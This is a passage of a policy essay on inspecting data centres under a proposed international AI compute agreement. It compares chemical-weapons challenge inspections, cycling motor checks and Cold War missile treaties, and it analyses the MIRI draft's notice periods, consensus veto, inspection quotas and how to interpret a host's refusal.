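Inside the site, the host can use managed access to protect whatever is unrelated to the suspicion. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

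An AI agreement could not simply copy this list. Chemical inspectors look for a substance, so a covered computer rarely matters to them. In a data centre, the covered computer could be the undeclared hardware, and logging it off could stop the forbidden work before inspectors saw it. A host could reasonably cover screens and cable labels, but not servers.

Random selection would transfer well from bicycle inspections to searches for AI compute. If a tenth of the rooms in a very large site held undeclared chips, inspectors who entered 30 rooms at random would have a 96 per cent chance of entering at least one of those rooms, and the rest of the site could stay closed.

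National law can weaken even a right to immediate inspection. Under the 1998 act that carries out the convention in the United States, the government has to obtain a search warrant if the owner of a site objects to a challenge inspection, much as the drug testers went to a French judge. The act also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception.

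No member appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, even after Syria joined in 2013 and investigators found that its forces had used chemical weapons. The OPCW sent fact-finding missions to Syria under other arrangements.

An accuser may hesitate because it may have to reveal intelligence, it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. States have rehearsed the procedure in exercises, but nobody knows how well it would work against a host with something to hide. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred violations, but the record alone cannot show whether it did, as with years of clean bicycle checks.

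### The draft agreement on AI

The researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their draft in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. To enforce these limits, it would require every state to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Each state would have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers within 120 days, and update it at least every 90 days.

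Several provisions would close gaps in the inspection of declared sites. A state would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice, except in an emergency. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction. One possible access standard is that inspectors be able to reach each cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites, modelled on those for chemical weapons. Any party could request one, but an executive council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. The host state would then have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors,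 who could pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

| Inspection | Notice before entry | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| UCI bicycle check | None | Nobody, and refusal brings a penalty |
| Nuclear complementary access | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit to the same site | The host, by refusing in breach of the protocol |
| Chemical challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours | Three-quarters of the executive council |
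| Draft AI challenge inspection | Up to 24 hours | The United States or China |

The 24-hour period would be short enough to prevent the removal of a large cluster. At 130 kg for each eight-chip server, 100,000 H100s weigh more than 1,600 tonnes, and nobody could remove them in a day while officials searched every lorry. But three servers, weighing about 390 kg in total, would exceed the 16-chip limit, and a van could take them away before the surveillance began. An operator could wipe the drives even faster. A state that first used the draft's dispute procedure would give the host more warning, because the host has up to five days to explain itself.

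The consensus rule is a more serious weakness. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it. Under the draft, it goes ahead only if both council members, the United States and China, agree, so each could block inspections of its own sites. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, so the mechanism would work mainly against other countries.

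Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort with its own intelligence services. Those efforts could reveal a violation, but they would not give inspectors access to a site. A rule that only a majority can stop an inspection would be stronger, though the two countries might refuse to sign an agreement that included it.

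The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory, which is far too few for a random search. Parshall's figures imply that inspectors would need about 330 random visits a year to be fairly sure of finding one hidden cluster of 2,048 chips in the United States. With good information, 20 visits could be enough. If one tip in ten were correct and inspectors always found the chips when the tip was correct, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site. If they found the chips at only half of those sites, the chance would fall to 64 per cent.

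The draft would apply at least partly to military data centres. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, so they would allow different methods at different sites, but the council would still need evidence that these sites were not training forbidden models. The draft does not specify what evidence would be enough, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other states might consider special treatment unfair. This matters because a state that could keep inspectors out by calling a building military would have an obvious place to hide a cluster.

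### Would rivals accept inspectors?

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors, although neither trusted the other and both had military secrets to protect. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, each country let the other's inspectors wait outside former missile factories. According to Scher and colleagues, the inspectors could weigh and scan the vehicles that came out, but could not enter the vehicles or the factories. Under the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

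Inspection at the gate is particularly relevant to AI because inspectors can check whether chips are entering or leaving a site without seeing the work inside. A gate inspection is more like a bicycle scan than a search of the building is.

Private companies also accept permanent inspectors when the law requires it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two in each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. But these inspectors work for the companies' own government, and a company might react very differently to inspectors from a rival country.

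A state's strongest reason to accept foreign inspectors would be fear that, without them, a rival's secret project could cause a catastrophe. It might think it worth losing some of its own secrets to prevent that. Scher and colleagues add another incentive by allowing only members of their agreement to own large clusters. A state that accepted inspections could keep using its chips, while one that stayed out would lose access to new ones.

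The first argument against letting inspectors in is that a company with the best model has more to lose from theft than one that is behind, and so does its government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information. The missile treaties offer limited reassurance, because watching a missile leave a factory does not enable an inspector to build one, while anyone who copies a model's weights has the model.

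Hosts also have reason to fear that inspectors may be spies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. The draft offers little protection against this. Its inspectors would be allowed to report only relevant information, but the agreement's technical body would have to give everything it received to both the United States and China. For training runs of more than 10^22 operations, developers would also have to let the body's staff see all their training code and data under supervision. A company in a third country might reasonably suspect that it was showing its work to two competitors.

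China was not a party to either missile treaty, so the United States and China do not have decades of experience inspecting each other's weapons. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. Neither government appears to have publicly offered inspections of this kind in 2026.

Rivals are therefore more likely to accept a count of chips than full access to their work. Inspectors could start with large commercial sites, whose locations are often already public, and watch the gates, read the power meters and check the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips. Checking what the chips computed would require much more trust, or devices that nobody has yet built, such as the traffic recorders. A limited start would miss secret work on declared chips, but it would expose little that a rival could steal.

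### How to read a refusal

A refusal makes a violation more likely, but how much more depends on how often honest hosts refuse. Suppose that p is the chance, before the request, that a site hides chips. A violator refuses entry with probability a and an honest host with probability b. After a refusal, the chance that the site hides chips is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Suppose a site has a 10 per cent chance of hiding chips, and violators refuse inspection 80 per cent of the time. If honest hosts refuse 20 per cent of the time because they fear theft, a refusal raises the chance that the site is hiding chips to only 31 per cent. If good managed access reduces honest refusals to 2 per cent, a refusal raises it to 82 per cent. Rules that protect a host's secrets therefore help the inspectors too, because honest hosts have less reason to refuse and a refusal becomes stronger evidence of a violation.

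Governments have obstructed inspectors both to hide weapons programs and for other reasons. North Korea turned away nuclear inspectors in 1993 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors for much of the 1990s, and many governments concluded that it was hiding banned weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Saddam Hussein had partly wanted to keep Iran unsure of what weapons Iraq had.

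A refusal should count as a breach of the duty to give access, not as proof of a hidden cluster. Similarly, the UCI can penalize a rider who refuses an equipment check without proving that the bicycle had a motor. The rider faces a suspension of one month to one year, a fine of 1,000 to 100,000 francs, or both. The team faces a suspension of one to six months, a fine of at least 5,000 francs, or both.

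Van den Driessche received a six-year ban for having a motor, so under the UCI's scale of penalties a rider in the same position might prefer to refuse the check. The UCI can reduce this temptation by seizing the bicycle or bringing a separate charge for obstruction, but AI inspectors could not seize a data centre. An AI agreement would need to penalise refusal at least as heavily as the violation it might conceal.

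Before imposing a penalty, inspectors should ask the host for other evidence. A military site that cannot admit foreigners might let them put a meter on its power supply. If the meter showed 5 megawatts, the site could be running at most about 5,000 H100s, at 1 kilowatt each. Newer chips could provide more compute for the same power. The agreement could count that whole capacity as undeclared until the host proved otherwise. An honest host could accept this if it had room under the agreed limit. A host that refused entry, metering and every other alternative would be much harder to believe.

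Inspectors would need to make a similar judgement about delay. A two-day wait at the gate would do little harm to a count of 100,000 chips if officials watched the exits from the start. Otherwise, chips could be removed during the wait, and an empty room would no longer be evidence that the site had been empty when the inspectors asked to enter.
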